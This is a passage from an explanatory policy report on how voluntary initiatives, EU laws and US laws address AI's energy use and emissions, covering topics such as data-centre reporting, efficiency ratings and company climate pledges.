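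Organisations apply to the Partnership on AI's board to join, and companies that join donate every year. The published rules do not require partners to follow the Partnership's guidance, and they include no procedure for auditing, penalising or expelling a partner. The board approves new partners, so it could presumably vote to remove one. But high energy use would be an odd reason for removal, because no partner has promised the Partnership to keep its energy use low.

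Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 for reasons unrelated to energy. It complained in its resignation letter that civil society's role was shrinking and that the Partnership had not changed its corporate members' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that enable mass surveillance.

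The Partnership says that partners contribute to its decisions but none can dictate them, and that half its board represents nonprofits. At least on paper, this answers the complaint about civil society's role, but not the one about companies' behaviour, because a seat on the Partnership's board gives a campaign group no say in how Google or Meta runs its business.

### What the Partnership has published on energy

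The Partnership on AI has published little on energy or emissions. Its main contribution is one guideline, "Measure and disclose environmental impacts", which is number 20 of 22 in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023). (Foundation models are roughly what the AI Act calls general-purpose models.) The checklist for the most advanced models in the 2024 guidance of the same name adds some detail. At a minimum, providers should have a process for evaluating energy use and carbon emissions, and should report the impacts of developing and deploying the model. The checklist also recommends that providers take environmental impacts into account when developing models and help app developers measure their own impacts.

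This guideline is at level 3 on the five-level scale because it calls for publication, whereas the AI Act requires only a confidential record. It also covers deployment, so it avoids the Act's uncertainty about inference. But it specifies no unit, method or deadline, and providers face no penalty for ignoring it.

Few providers had followed it a year later. Pratt and Tanjaya reviewed twelve model providers in November 2024 for a Partnership progress report, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*. They rated the providers' reporting on environmental impact "low", which on their scale means that no more than three providers reported on it, or that some did so only in part. Six of the twelve are on the Partnership's list of partners.

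The Partnership then looked at a wider group of companies. Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell (2025), in *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, read the formal reports of 25 technology companies and 25 others:

| Subject mentioned in formal reports | Technology companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI's adverse environmental impacts | 12 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Risk of cyberattacks, data loss and system failure | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |

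The researchers counted any relevant wording, however vague, and gave companies the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases. Almost none of the disclosures about AI's effects on people and society contained numbers. The researchers withheld the companies' names because they did not want to "name and shame". Publicity is about the only pressure a body without formal powers can apply, and the Partnership chose not to apply it here. The study used public documents, so it did not need to offer anonymity to get companies to cooperate.

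The latest text, Partnership on AI's draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), is meant to help companies cover AI in their financial and sustainability reports. It lists energy, water and biodiversity among the impacts to consider, but creates no new reporting requirement. Under the draft, companies should disclose only information that is "material", meaning it could reasonably be expected to influence readers' decisions, and each company judges this for itself. A company could decide that its AI electricity use is not material, or include it in a total for the whole business, and still follow the recommendations.

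The Partnership can get more from its partners when it makes a subject a priority. Eighteen organisations that support its framework on AI-generated media submitted case studies, which the Partnership published and analysed. It has no similar programme for energy. It plans to open a public Progress Hub in spring 2027, where organisations will describe their work to make AI more responsible, and an annual report will assess the results. Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's chief executive, said of the responsible AI field, "What it lacks is proof." The Hub could provide some proof on energy if partners chose to submit figures, but the Partnership's plan for 2027 to 2031 focuses on trust, human connection, well-being and shared prosperity.

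### Who checks the other initiatives

The French government launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union. Members endorse a "shared vision" that supports standard metrics, life-cycle assessments and ways for companies to report their impacts. New members can join through an online form, and the Coalition displays their logos on its website.

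The Coalition for Sustainable AI says that membership carries no binding or financial commitment. It starts no projects of its own, and members do not automatically endorse the projects it lists. The Coalition is useful as a meeting place, and its common agenda for standards bodies may become important, but a company's logo on its website does not show that the company has measured its energy use or emissions.

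The Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, which European data-centre operators and trade associations set up in 2021, has much more specific targets. New data centres should have a power usage effectiveness (PUE) at full capacity of no more than 1.3 in cool climates and 1.4 in warm ones. Signatories also promised to match 75% of their electricity use with renewable or carbon-free energy by the end of 2025, and all of it by the end of 2030. Outside auditors check the larger operators, while small ones can declare their own compliance. The Pact is a private agreement and cannot impose a public fine, so an operator that fails mainly risks losing its status as a signatory.

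The PUE target is a level 5 rule because it sets a limit, but the limit applies only to overheads. The data centre in the hypothetical training run has a PUE of 1.15, so it would comply easily. If the developer trained for twice as long, its electricity use would double and the data centre would still comply.

Salesforce, the AI platform Hugging Face and other partners launched the AI Energy Score at the same summit as the Coalition. It compares models instead of buildings. Testers run each model on the same type of chip, measure the electricity it uses to answer 1,000 queries for a given task, and award one to five stars. Anyone with the right hardware can repeat the test on an open model. For closed models, the developers have to run the test and share the results themselves, so a company can choose not to submit a model it expects to do badly.

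The test measures only the electricity the chips use. In Google's broader count, AI chips used 0.14 of the 0.24 watt-hours for a median prompt, so a similar test would miss about 40% of the energy. The omission matters little when comparing two models on identical hardware, but it makes the score a poor estimate of a service's total energy use.

| Initiative | Highest level it calls for | Who checks | What happens on a breach |
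|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | 3: publication | Nobody, apart from occasional surveys | Nothing |
| Coalition for Sustainable AI | 1: naming the impact | Nobody | Nothing |
| Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact | 5: limits on overheads | Auditors for larger operators | Possible loss of signatory status |
| AI Energy Score | 3: publication | Testers for open models, developers for closed ones | No score |
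| Company climate pledges | 4: reduction | Mainly the company | Bad publicity |

### Company pledges and reported emissions

The biggest technology companies made their climate pledges before the boom in generative AI. Their sustainability reports from 2025 show how far they had moved in the wrong direction:

| Company | Pledge | Change in total reported emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Net zero by 2030, including halving emissions from 2019 | Up 51% from 2019 to 2024 |
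| Microsoft | Carbon negative by 2030 | Up 23% from 2020 to 2024 |
| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | Up 33% from 2019 to 2024 |

"Net zero" means cutting emissions and removing as much carbon from the air as the company still emits. "Carbon negative" means removing more than it emits. To halve its 2019 emissions by 2030, Google would have to cut its 2024 level by about two-thirds.

AI did not cause all of this growth. Amazon's total includes its deliveries, for example, and all three totals include suppliers' emissions. Google also reported that its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 but that emissions from that electricity fell by 12%. The 12% figure is market-based, so it depends partly on Google's purchases of clean power.

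Operational emissions, which exclude most suppliers, grew even faster, rising by an average of 150% at four leading AI-focused companies between 2020 and 2023, according to ITU's *Measuring what matters* (2025). More recent reports give little reason to expect a quick reversal. Associated Press' *AI's arrival complicates Big Tech climate goals* (2026) describes fears that the industry is locking in more fossil fuel use. Techstrong's *Big Tech Was Green Until AI Needed a Few More Gigawatts* (2026) counts about 90 gigawatts of announced on-site power generation for US data centres, though only about 2 gigawatts are operating. It also describes the conflict between Amazon's climate commitments and a huge gas-powered project in West Texas.

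A company that misses its own target usually faces no formal consequence. In 2023 the Science Based Targets initiative, a private body that assesses climate targets, removed Amazon's commitment from its list because Amazon had not submitted a target for approval in time. Amazon kept its 2040 climate pledge.

### The case for voluntary work

Voluntary bodies can act quickly. The Partnership recommended environmental disclosure in October 2023, almost two years before the AI Act's energy record became compulsory. Voluntary bodies can also work across borders, whereas no single regulator covers a model that a company trains in Texas, hosts in Ireland and sells in Japan.

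Voluntary initiatives can also develop methods that legislators later adopt. An industry consortium called The Green Grid introduced PUE in 2007, international standards bodies later adopted it, and EU law now uses it in data centre reporting. If legislators also adopted the AI Energy Score or one of the new standards, it could matter far more than it does now, without enforcement. But industry took years to agree on PUE, and legislators took years more to make its reporting compulsory, so this benefit comes slowly even when the voluntary work is fast.

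The evidence that voluntary efforts change companies' behaviour is much weaker. *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?* (Sampatsing, Vos and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 11 people at 10 organisations in the Netherlands between April and June 2024. The organisations used AI, but only some built their own. They included two banks, two consultancies, a chip company, a humanitarian charity and three tiny AI firms.

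All 11 participants knew that AI harms the environment, but nine named efficiency as a main reason for adopting it. Only one worked for a company that monitored AI's environmental impact, using a tool that estimates the carbon footprint of cloud services. Four others tracked how many tokens their models processed, mainly for other purposes such as controlling costs. Six reported no effort to reduce the impact. The other five mentioned measures such as choosing smaller models, storing answers for reuse, and not using AI where a simpler tool would do.

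The company that monitored its footprint was not among the five that tried to reduce theirs. Its AI board had judged the impact very small, although the participant disagreed. So no participant described a company that both measured its impact and tried to reduce it, which a company would need to do to know whether its efforts worked.

Several participants blamed the big technology companies for not providing the necessary data. One founder complained that customers cannot see how much carbon dioxide a question to a chatbot produces. This is a problem for any voluntary scheme aimed at companies that use AI, because even willing companies depend on their providers' figures.

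Eleven interviews are too few to show how common these practices are, and some companies may have improved since 2024. The researchers used their own contacts and those of the consultancy Accenture to find people who knew about their company's approach to sustainability. The results are probably too favourable, because a company with such an employee is likely to do more than average. A much larger review had similar findings. According to Eco-Business' *In data*, the AI Company Data Initiative examined public information on more than 1,000 companies and found that most lacked strategies for AI's social and environmental risks.

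The interviews do not show that law works better. Ten participants said the AI Act had no effect on them, but it was not yet in force. The EU's corporate sustainability reporting directive was in force, and six participants said their companies complied with it, although the companies' reports did not necessarily cover AI separately. Pratt and Tanjaya, researchers at the Partnership, do not expect voluntary action to be enough, and want policymakers to require documentation where companies' incentives conflict with society's interests.

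### When a promise becomes enforceable

Climate promises are voluntary, but consumer law applies when a company makes one in its advertising. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, and the Commission's 2012 Green Guides explain how it applies this rule to environmental claims. A company that advertises carbon offsets, for example, needs reliable scientific evidence that they represent real reductions. The Guides are not binding, so the Commission has to prove that a claim was deceptive. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, but it can order the company to stop and seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company disobeys. Consumers cannot sue under the Act, though many can under state laws.

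EU law is now stricter. Directive 2024/825, which member states have had to apply since 27 September 2026, adds several rules on claims to consumers:

- A company may not claim, on the basis of offsets, that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on greenhouse gas emissions.
- It may not use a general claim such as "green" or "eco-friendly" unless it can show recognised excellent environmental performance.
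- A promise about future performance needs a public, detailed and realistic plan with measurable targets, and an independent expert must check progress regularly.
- A sustainability label needs a certification scheme with independent monitoring, unless a public authority created it.

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical training run buys offsets for all 23,800 tonnes of its emissions on the dirtier grid and advertises its chatbot as "carbon neutral". The claim might be lawful in the United States if the offsets were sound and the advertising explained what they covered, but it would be unlawful in the EU however good the offsets were. The developer could still advertise there that it funds a forest project, as long as it did not imply that the project cancelled out the chatbot's emissions.

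The rule on future promises could affect company pledges the most. If a company uses "net zero by 2030" to attract European consumers, a national authority or court can ask for the plan and the expert's findings. Under the rule on labels, if a company showed consumers its AI Energy Score as a mark of environmental quality, the score would probably count as a sustainability label and need independent monitoring. For large breaches across several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in the countries concerned.

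Courts were already willing to act under older rules. In August 2025 a Frankfurt court barred Apple from advertising a watch as "CO2-neutral" in Germany after a campaign group sued. Apple based the claim partly on a forestry project in Paraguay, but the leases on most of the land were due to expire in 2029. The court held that consumers would expect the carbon to stay stored for much longer.

These rules cover specific or misleading claims better than vague optimism about AI. Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026), a campaign group, examined claims that AI will help the climate and concluded that they obscure generative AI's impact by grouping all AI together. The claim that "AI can cut emissions" may be true of software that balances a power grid but irrelevant to a chatbot. It would be hard to prove unlawful unless a company used it to sell a particular product. The new EU rules also apply to consumer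 marketing, so they do not directly cover a cloud company's promises to a bank.

A company buying AI services, such as a bank, can protect itself through its contract. Microsoft, for example, expects some of its largest suppliers to use only carbon-free electricity by 2030. An AI customer could similarly set an energy limit per query. The contract should include a payment or a right to cancel if the supplier exceeds the limit, because the customer would struggle to prove that extra emissions had cost it money. Large customers can negotiate such terms, but a firm of ten people has little hope of doing so with Google or OpenAI.

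Investors can sue over false statements that affect a company's share price. Under US securities law, they generally have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly about something important, and that they lost money as a result. A missed climate target is rarely enough, because the law protects forecasts that come with proper warnings. False statements about the present or the past are riskier than forecasts. In 2024 Keurig, a coffee company, paid a $1.5 million penalty after the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that its annual reports had made inaccurate statements about recycling its pods. The Partnership's draft recommendations could therefore have some indirect legal effect, since they encourage companies to put information about AI in formal reports, where errors carry more legal risk than on a website.

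Shareholders can also apply pressure without suing, as the US group As You Sow (2025) does through talks with companies and shareholder advocacy. But US shareholder resolutions are usually advisory, so management can ignore even one that wins a majority.

Consumer and investor law mostly punishes companies for what they say, which gives companies a reason to disclose less. When Google published a figure for the energy used by a prompt, it gave regulators and investors a claim to check. A competitor that publishes no figure and makes no pledge faces much less legal risk, even if its chatbot uses ten times as much electricity per prompt.

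## Which other EU laws reach AI's energy use and emissions?

EU laws require data-centre operators to report the energy and water use of all but their smallest sites every year, and require the biggest companies to publish their emissions. These laws cover much of the electricity that AI uses in Europe, for both training and inference. But the reporting is by data centre or by company, so it does not show how much electricity any particular model used.

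### What data centres must report

Article 12 of the EU's revised Energy Efficiency Directive (2023) requires member states to make data-centre owners and operators publish information on their sites' energy performance every year. It applies to sites whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, enough for about 400 of the accelerators in the hypothetical training run. Data centres for defence and civil protection are exempt.

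The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). By 15 May each year, operators must send a European database a separate set of figures for each site, covering the previous calendar year. The main ones are:

- total energy use, and the part that the computing equipment uses
- water taken in, including drinking water
- waste heat that somebody else reuses
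- renewable energy, divided into certificates, purchase contracts and generation on site
- the capacity of the servers and storage

The database uses these figures to calculate four ratios, including PUE and water usage effectiveness (WUE), which is the litres of water taken in per kilowatt-hour of computing energy.

The Energy Efficiency Directive doesn't require data centre operators to report greenhouse gas emissions. *Beyond the Energy Efficiency Directive* (Lenoir, Valdivia and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of the law's most serious gaps, along with its failure to cover emissions from making the hardware or account for local water scarcity. The first gap is the easiest to work around. Operators report each site's municipality and electricity use, so an authority can estimate emissions by multiplying the electricity use by the carbon intensity of the local grid. These reports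 don't show which AI models used the electricity. The AI Act's energy record does identify the model, but it leaves out the grid, which an authority would need to know to make the same estimate.

The Directive also imposes one duty to act, a level 4 rule that requires data centres with a total rated energy input above one megawatt to use their waste heat. It has a generous exception for cases where this is technically or economically unfeasible. According to Lenoir and colleagues, France has gone further with a December 2025 decree that requires operators to reuse 20% of their excess heat.

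### Who can see the figures

Under the Directive, operators must publish their figures, except for trade secrets. But the Delegated Regulation makes each site's figures confidential. The Commission can see all of them, and each government can see those for its own territory. The public can see national and EU-wide totals and averages. It can see national averages for a size or type of data centre only if at least three sites fall into that category.

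This clause binds the authorities, not the operators, although according to the Regulation's preamble, operators are expected to publish their figures. If an operator does not, the authorities will not publish them on its behalf. The law is therefore formally at level 3 but mostly at level 2 in practice.

Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, traced the clause to Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Legal experts warned that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. They have a good case against a blanket clause, because EU law on access to environmental information lets authorities withhold commercial secrets only after weighing the public interest in each request. Authorities also cannot use commercial secrecy to withhold information on emissions into the environment, but this rule may help less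 here, since a data centre's electricity use is not itself an emission.

Members of the European Parliament then asked the Commission to delete the clause, as Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap 'unlawful' secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* reported. The Commission's March 2026 draft of new rules kept it, except for information on a planned public label. By September, a legal challenge to obtain the figures was under way, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026).

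### How complete the first reports were

Only 770 data centres took part in the first round, which covered 2023. That was 35% of an estimated 2,199, according to *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability* (2025), a study by AIT, Borderstep and EY for the Commission. The study had no usable data from six member states. Germany accounted for 335 of the 770. In Ireland, where data centres used 21% of all electricity in 2023, 18 of an estimated 123 took part.

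The 35% is only an approximate compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 2,199 sites are above the threshold. Coverage looks lower when measured by electricity use. The reporting sites used 19.8 GWh each on average, or roughly 15 TWh together. The Commission estimates that EU data centres used 68 TWh in 2024, so the first round of reporting may have covered less than a quarter of the total.

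The figures submitted varied in quality, and the researchers judged about 77% of the reporting sites to be reliable. One recurring difficulty was colocation, in which customers install their own servers in an operator's building. The operator supplies the power and cooling but often does not know what the servers are doing, and its contracts may forbid it to share what it does know.

Later rounds have not solved these problems. Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) found that 104 Dutch data centres reported for 2024, 24 more than the year before, but 27% of them gave no energy figures. Those sites made up almost half of the floor space, so the gaps were mostly in large buildings. The Dutch industry association counts 186 commercial data centres, according to Gore-Langton's *Most major Dutch data centres keep energy usage secret* (2026). Uptime Institute's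 *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) found that the Netherlands is the most open member state and that worries about confidentiality had compromised the second round across the EU.

### The rating scheme of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission adopted a second set of rules, the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres*. The database will use the reported figures to produce an electronic label for each site. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027 and will be public.

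The label grades two ratios from A to G. According to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*, a PUE of 1.15 or lower earns an A and one above 1.9 earns a G. For water, 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour or lower earns an A and anything above 1.0 earns a G. Microsoft had unsuccessfully asked for an easier water scale, with the best grade below 0.3 and the worst above 2.0. The label also covers where the site's energy comes from, whether the site can adjust its demand to help the grid, and whether it is ready to pass on its waste heat. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) says the Commission added a separate indicator for nuclear power in July, after an earlier draft that covered only renewables.

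Suppose the hypothetical training run took place in an EU data centre with a PUE of 1.15 that evaporates one litre of water per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. The site would get an A for energy but probably a G for water, because the label counts all the water a site takes in, which is somewhat more than it evaporates. The two grades are related, since evaporating water reduces the electricity needed for cooling. Which grade matters more depends on whether the site is in a dry region.

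CCIA, a technology trade association, objects that the EU's first data centre rating scheme overlooks engineering and geographic realities (Peters, 2026). The scheme partly addresses this objection, because the labels must come with a document explaining the effects of climate, size and age, and the Commission intends them mainly for comparing data centres in the same region.

More seriously, the label ignores how efficiently the servers work. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised the March draft for this. PUE can even get worse when a site cuts its electricity use. If a site's servers use 100 units of electricity and its cooling and other overheads use 15, its PUE is 1.15. If the operator then installs chips that do the same work with 80 units, and the overheads stay at 15, total consumption falls from 115 units to 95, but the PUE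 rises to about 1.19 and the site loses its A rating.

The scheme moves efficiency up to level 3 but leaves total consumption at level 2, because the grades are ratios. The size categories in the 2024 rules do not help much either. The largest starts at 10 megawatts, so it groups the hypothetical 24-megawatt run with a site forty times as big.

Parliament and the Council had two months to object to the scheme and could extend that period by two more. No objection was known as of early December 2026. A first review is due by the end of 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Under the July draft, the review would consider grades for computing equipment, a single overall score and some auditing of the figures, which operators currently report themselves.

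### Minimum standards, and what they can't do

EU law sets no minimum performance standards for data centres, but the Commission plans to propose some in the second quarter of 2027, after a public consultation that closes on 14 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The proposal is due well before the end of the supporting study, which runs for 24 months from early 2026. Parliament and the Council took just over two years to adopt the last revision of the Energy Efficiency Directive, and at that pace the standards would not become binding before the middle of 2029.

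An earlier study for the Commission, Borderstep Institute's *Assessment of next steps to promote the energy performance and sustainability* (2025), proposed standards for PUE, water use and the share of renewable energy. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) supports work on the rating scheme but opposes minimum standards at this stage. The patchy data are some reason to wait, although they are patchy partly because the industry's own reports are incomplete.

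Such standards would be at level 5, but only for overheads. The Commission estimates that the average PUE in Europe is 1.6, and that cutting a data centre's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 saves 25% of its electricity. It also expects the EU's data-centre capacity to grow from 12 gigawatts in 2025 to 28 in 2030, according to The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026). If every site in Europe made that improvement and the servers stayed equally busy, total consumption would still rise by about 75%.

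### Germany's binding targets

Germany already has limits of this kind. Its Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 applies to data centres from 300 kilowatts. As passed, it contains these targets:

| Subject | Data centres opened before July 2026 | Data centres opened from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest PUE allowed | 1.5 from July 2027, 1.3 from July 2030 | 1.2, within two years of opening |
| Reuse of energy as heat | No target | 10%, rising to 20% for sites opened from July 2028 |
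| Renewable electricity | 50% since 2024, 100% from 2027 | 50%, then 100% from 2027 |

(The 2025 study for the Commission gives a PUE of 1.3 for new sites and some earlier dates, but it relied on the draft bill.)

This is the clearest level 5 rule in Europe specific to data centres. Operators can meet its 100% renewable target by buying certificates, so its effect on emissions is smaller than the target suggests. Fines under the Act go up to €100,000, which is little for the owner of a large AI data centre.

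The targets may not last. The parties that formed Germany's government in 2025 agreed to simplify the Act and cut it back to what EU law requires. EU law doesn't yet limit PUE, so following that agreement strictly would remove the German limit before a European one replaced it.

### Permission for new sites

All these rules apply to data centres already running. The Environmental Impact Assessment Directive applies earlier, when a developer asks for permission to build. It does not list data centres, so authorities usually treat them as industrial or urban development and decide case by case whether a full assessment is necessary. A full assessment is compulsory if the site includes a gas-fired power station with a heat output of 300 megawatts or more.

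If there is an assessment, the developer must describe the project's likely significant effects, including its energy demand, water use and effect on the climate. The public can read the report and comment on it. The authority must take the results into account and can attach conditions, but it can still approve a project that will cause very high emissions. The Directive is therefore at level 3, and at level 4 where an authority requires reductions.

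Le Goff (2025), in *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI*, objects that these assessments do nothing about existing sites and do not adequately consider the cumulative effect of AI's expansion. An Irish case shows how narrow they can be. Apple applied to build one data hall at Athenry, County Galway, as the first of up to eight. Two residents argued that the planning board should have assessed the whole plan. In 2019, after Apple had given up on the project, the Supreme Court held that the board had to assess the hall Apple had applied for, and consider the later ones only as far as was practical.

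Limited grid capacity has restrained data-centre growth more effectively. Lenoir and colleagues report that Ireland's energy regulator imposed a de facto moratorium on new data-centre connections in Dublin after the grid operator warned in 2021 that demand was becoming unsustainable.

EU policy is moving towards faster data-centre construction. The Commission wants to triple the EU's capacity, with the planned Cloud and AI Development Act as its main legislative tool. The Act's most relevant energy provision is its link to the rating scheme. According to the March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), the ratings will be used to assess data centres' sustainability under the Act. If a good rating brought faster permits or public money, operators would have a reason to reduce their overheads, but an operator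 that did without those benefits could ignore the rating.

Critics worry more about the plan for data-centre "acceleration zones". *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, argues that the zones raise doubts about public participation and environmental oversight. New environmental obligations look unlikely for now, based on a leaked draft reported in late November in Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026).

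### What large companies must publish and prevent

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) applies to companies rather than buildings. Companies it covers must publish their energy use and greenhouse gas emissions, including their suppliers' emissions, wherever these are material. The reporting standards require them to give emissions from purchased electricity by both the location-based and the market-based method, so they cannot publish only the lower figure, as Google could with its 0.03 grams per prompt. An auditor must also check the report, though only to a limited standard.

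The EU cut the Directive back sharply in February 2026 through a law known as Omnibus I, which also changed the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD):

| | CSRD | CSDDD |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | More than €450 million in EU turnover and a large enough EU subsidiary or branch | More than €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
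| New rules apply from | Financial years starting in 2027, or 2028 for non-EU parent companies | July 2029 |

The CSRD is at level 3 and, unlike the rules for data centres, can include computing done anywhere in the world. But it doesn't require a separate figure for AI. A developer that rents its computing reports the resulting emissions together with those from its other suppliers, such as furniture makers and airlines. The employee threshold can also exclude AI companies that have only a few hundred staff but use very large amounts of electricity.

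EU accounting law requires member states to set penalties for breaching the CSRD, though these differ from country to country. Le Goff therefore goes too far in arguing that the CSRD has no sanctions for non-compliance. Le Goff also doubts that companies' reports will be complete and consistent enough to compare, which is a stronger objection.

The CSDDD requires companies to look for serious harm to people and the environment in their own operations and supply chains, and then prevent or reduce it. This goes beyond publication and puts the law at level 4. A cloud company might have to act if a chip factory that supplies it poisoned a river or used so much water that local people did not have enough.

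The Directive defines environmental harm mainly through a list of treaties on subjects such as mercury, hazardous waste and endangered species, and the Paris climate agreement is not on the list. The original version separately required each company to adopt a climate transition plan, but Omnibus I deleted that requirement. The Directive could still cover some of the pollution from making AI hardware, but hardly any of the emissions from running it, such as carbon dioxide from power stations.

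### One building, many customers

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical training run rents space in a shared data centre in Frankfurt. A bank and a video-streaming service use the same building, which consumes 300,000 MWh in the year. The training run accounts for 59,600 MWh of that, about a fifth. The operator reports the 300,000 MWh total, so an official who reads the report can't tell how much of the electricity the AI developer used or which model it trained. If the run began on 1 December, about a third of it would fall into one year's report and the rest into the next.

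If the developer moves the run to Texas, the European data-centre figures no longer include it, even if most of the model's users are in Europe. Users often rely on data centres in other countries. Lenoir and colleagues cite an official estimate that data centres abroad host 53% of France's digital use.

| Law | Level | Run in Frankfurt | Run in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Efficiency Directive, reporting | 2 for each site, 3 for national totals | Inside the site's 300,000 MWh | Nothing |
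| Rating scheme, from 2027 | 3 for efficiency | Grades for the building | Nothing |
| German Energy Efficiency Act | 5 for overheads | A PUE limit for the building | Nothing |
| Environmental impact assessment | 3, or 4 with conditions | A forecast made before construction | Nothing |
| CSRD | 3 | Inside a company's total | Inside a company's total |
| CSDDD, from 2029 | 4 for listed harms | Some pollution by suppliers | Some pollution by suppliers |

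The EU carbon market, which puts a price on power stations' emissions, also covers the electricity in Frankfurt but not in Texas.

Colocation operators commonly meter each customer's electricity for billing, so separating one customer's use from another's is not technically difficult. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act requires a data centre that serves other companies to tell each of them every year how much energy is directly attributable to it. Only the customer receives this figure, which covers everything it ran there rather than a single model. But a developer that trained a model in such a data centre would find it hard to justify entering "N/A" for training energy in its AI Act documentation by saying that its supplier gave it no information.

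## Which US laws reach AI's energy use and emissions?

No federal law in the United States requires an AI developer to report how much energy a model uses or what emissions it causes. If the hypothetical training run moved from Frankfurt to Texas, the developer would have no American equivalent of the European reports to file. Federal law mainly regulates emissions from power plant smokestacks. The states do more, through company emissions reports, electricity prices and decisions about what may be built.

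### Reporting bills in Congress

In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Department of Energy to draft reporting requirements for AI data centres, covering embodied carbon, water and waste heat, according to *Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts* (Jhaveri and Palat, 2025). President Trump revoked the order six months later. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate disclosure rule for listed companies in 2024, but suspended it before it took effect and stopped defending it in court in 2025.

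The most complete attempt to fill the gap is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senator Edward Markey and four other Democrats. A 2024 version would have set up only a voluntary framework, as Barnabi described in *Lawmakers introduce legislation to measure, report environmental impacts of AI*. Under the new one, anyone operating an AI data centre of more than 50 megawatts would have to report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year. The reports would cover:

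- electricity use and its sources, including on-site and backup generation
- PUE, performance per watt and carbon intensity per task
- water use, and local air and water pollution
- electronic waste, noise and light

The EPA would publish the reports, apart from trade secrets, which puts the bill at level 3 on the five-level scale. The bill explicitly covers training and inference, so it avoids the dispute over the wording of the EU's energy record. "Carbon intensity per task" would also provide information about the models themselves, which no European data-centre rule does.

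The bill's enforcement clause is weak. The EPA could fine an operator only if the operator had submitted no report six months after the deadline. An operator that submitted a poor report would at most be asked to correct it. The bill also sets no date by which the EPA must finish the reporting rules, so an EPA opposed to the law could take years to write them.

The bill is unlikely to have any effect soon. The U.S. Senate referred it to its environment committee on 9 June 2026, and the House version went to two committees. The House version's six sponsors are all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), but Republicans control both chambers until January.

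### A federal survey of data centres

On 27 November 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, proposed an annual energy survey of every data centre with at least one megawatt of computing capacity (Voltgrid News, *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey*, 2026). The survey would start in 2027 and collect the previous year's figures. Public comments close on 26 January 2027.

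The agency expects 1,400 survey responses a year, each taking about nine hours and costing about $830. That cost is trivial for a building full of accelerators, and should be weighed against companies' complaints about the burden of reporting. *Protecting Consumers from Rising Energy Prices*, a fact sheet from Representative Tonko's office, puts the number of data centres in the country at more than 4,000, so either most of them are below one megawatt or the survey will miss many.

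The November notice does not say whether responding is mandatory. The EIA ran three voluntary pilots in 2026, which TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026) described as steps towards a compulsory survey. A letter published by the Office of Senator Warren had asked the agency to make annual reporting mandatory and to include hourly and peak consumption.

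The EIA would publish only aggregate figures from the survey, under a law that protects the confidentiality of official statistics. That law also allows the answers to be used only for statistical purposes, so another agency could not use them to check an operator's claims or enforce a limit. The survey would be at level 3 for national totals but would barely reach level 2 for an individual site, because the EIA cannot use the site's record to regulate anything.

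### What the December 2026 law changed

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) became law on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). It is nearly 500 pages long and mainly about permitting, but it has two provisions on data centres.

One will require utilities to report separately how much electricity they sell to data centres, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026), written before the final vote. To collect the figures, the EIA must change its existing form for utilities, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. The EIA already publishes most of the data from that form utility by utility, so the public may learn how much electricity data centres use in a particular utility's territory. However, the utility has no reason to know whether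 a customer's servers train models or stream films, and electricity from a data centre's own turbines never passes through the utility's meter.

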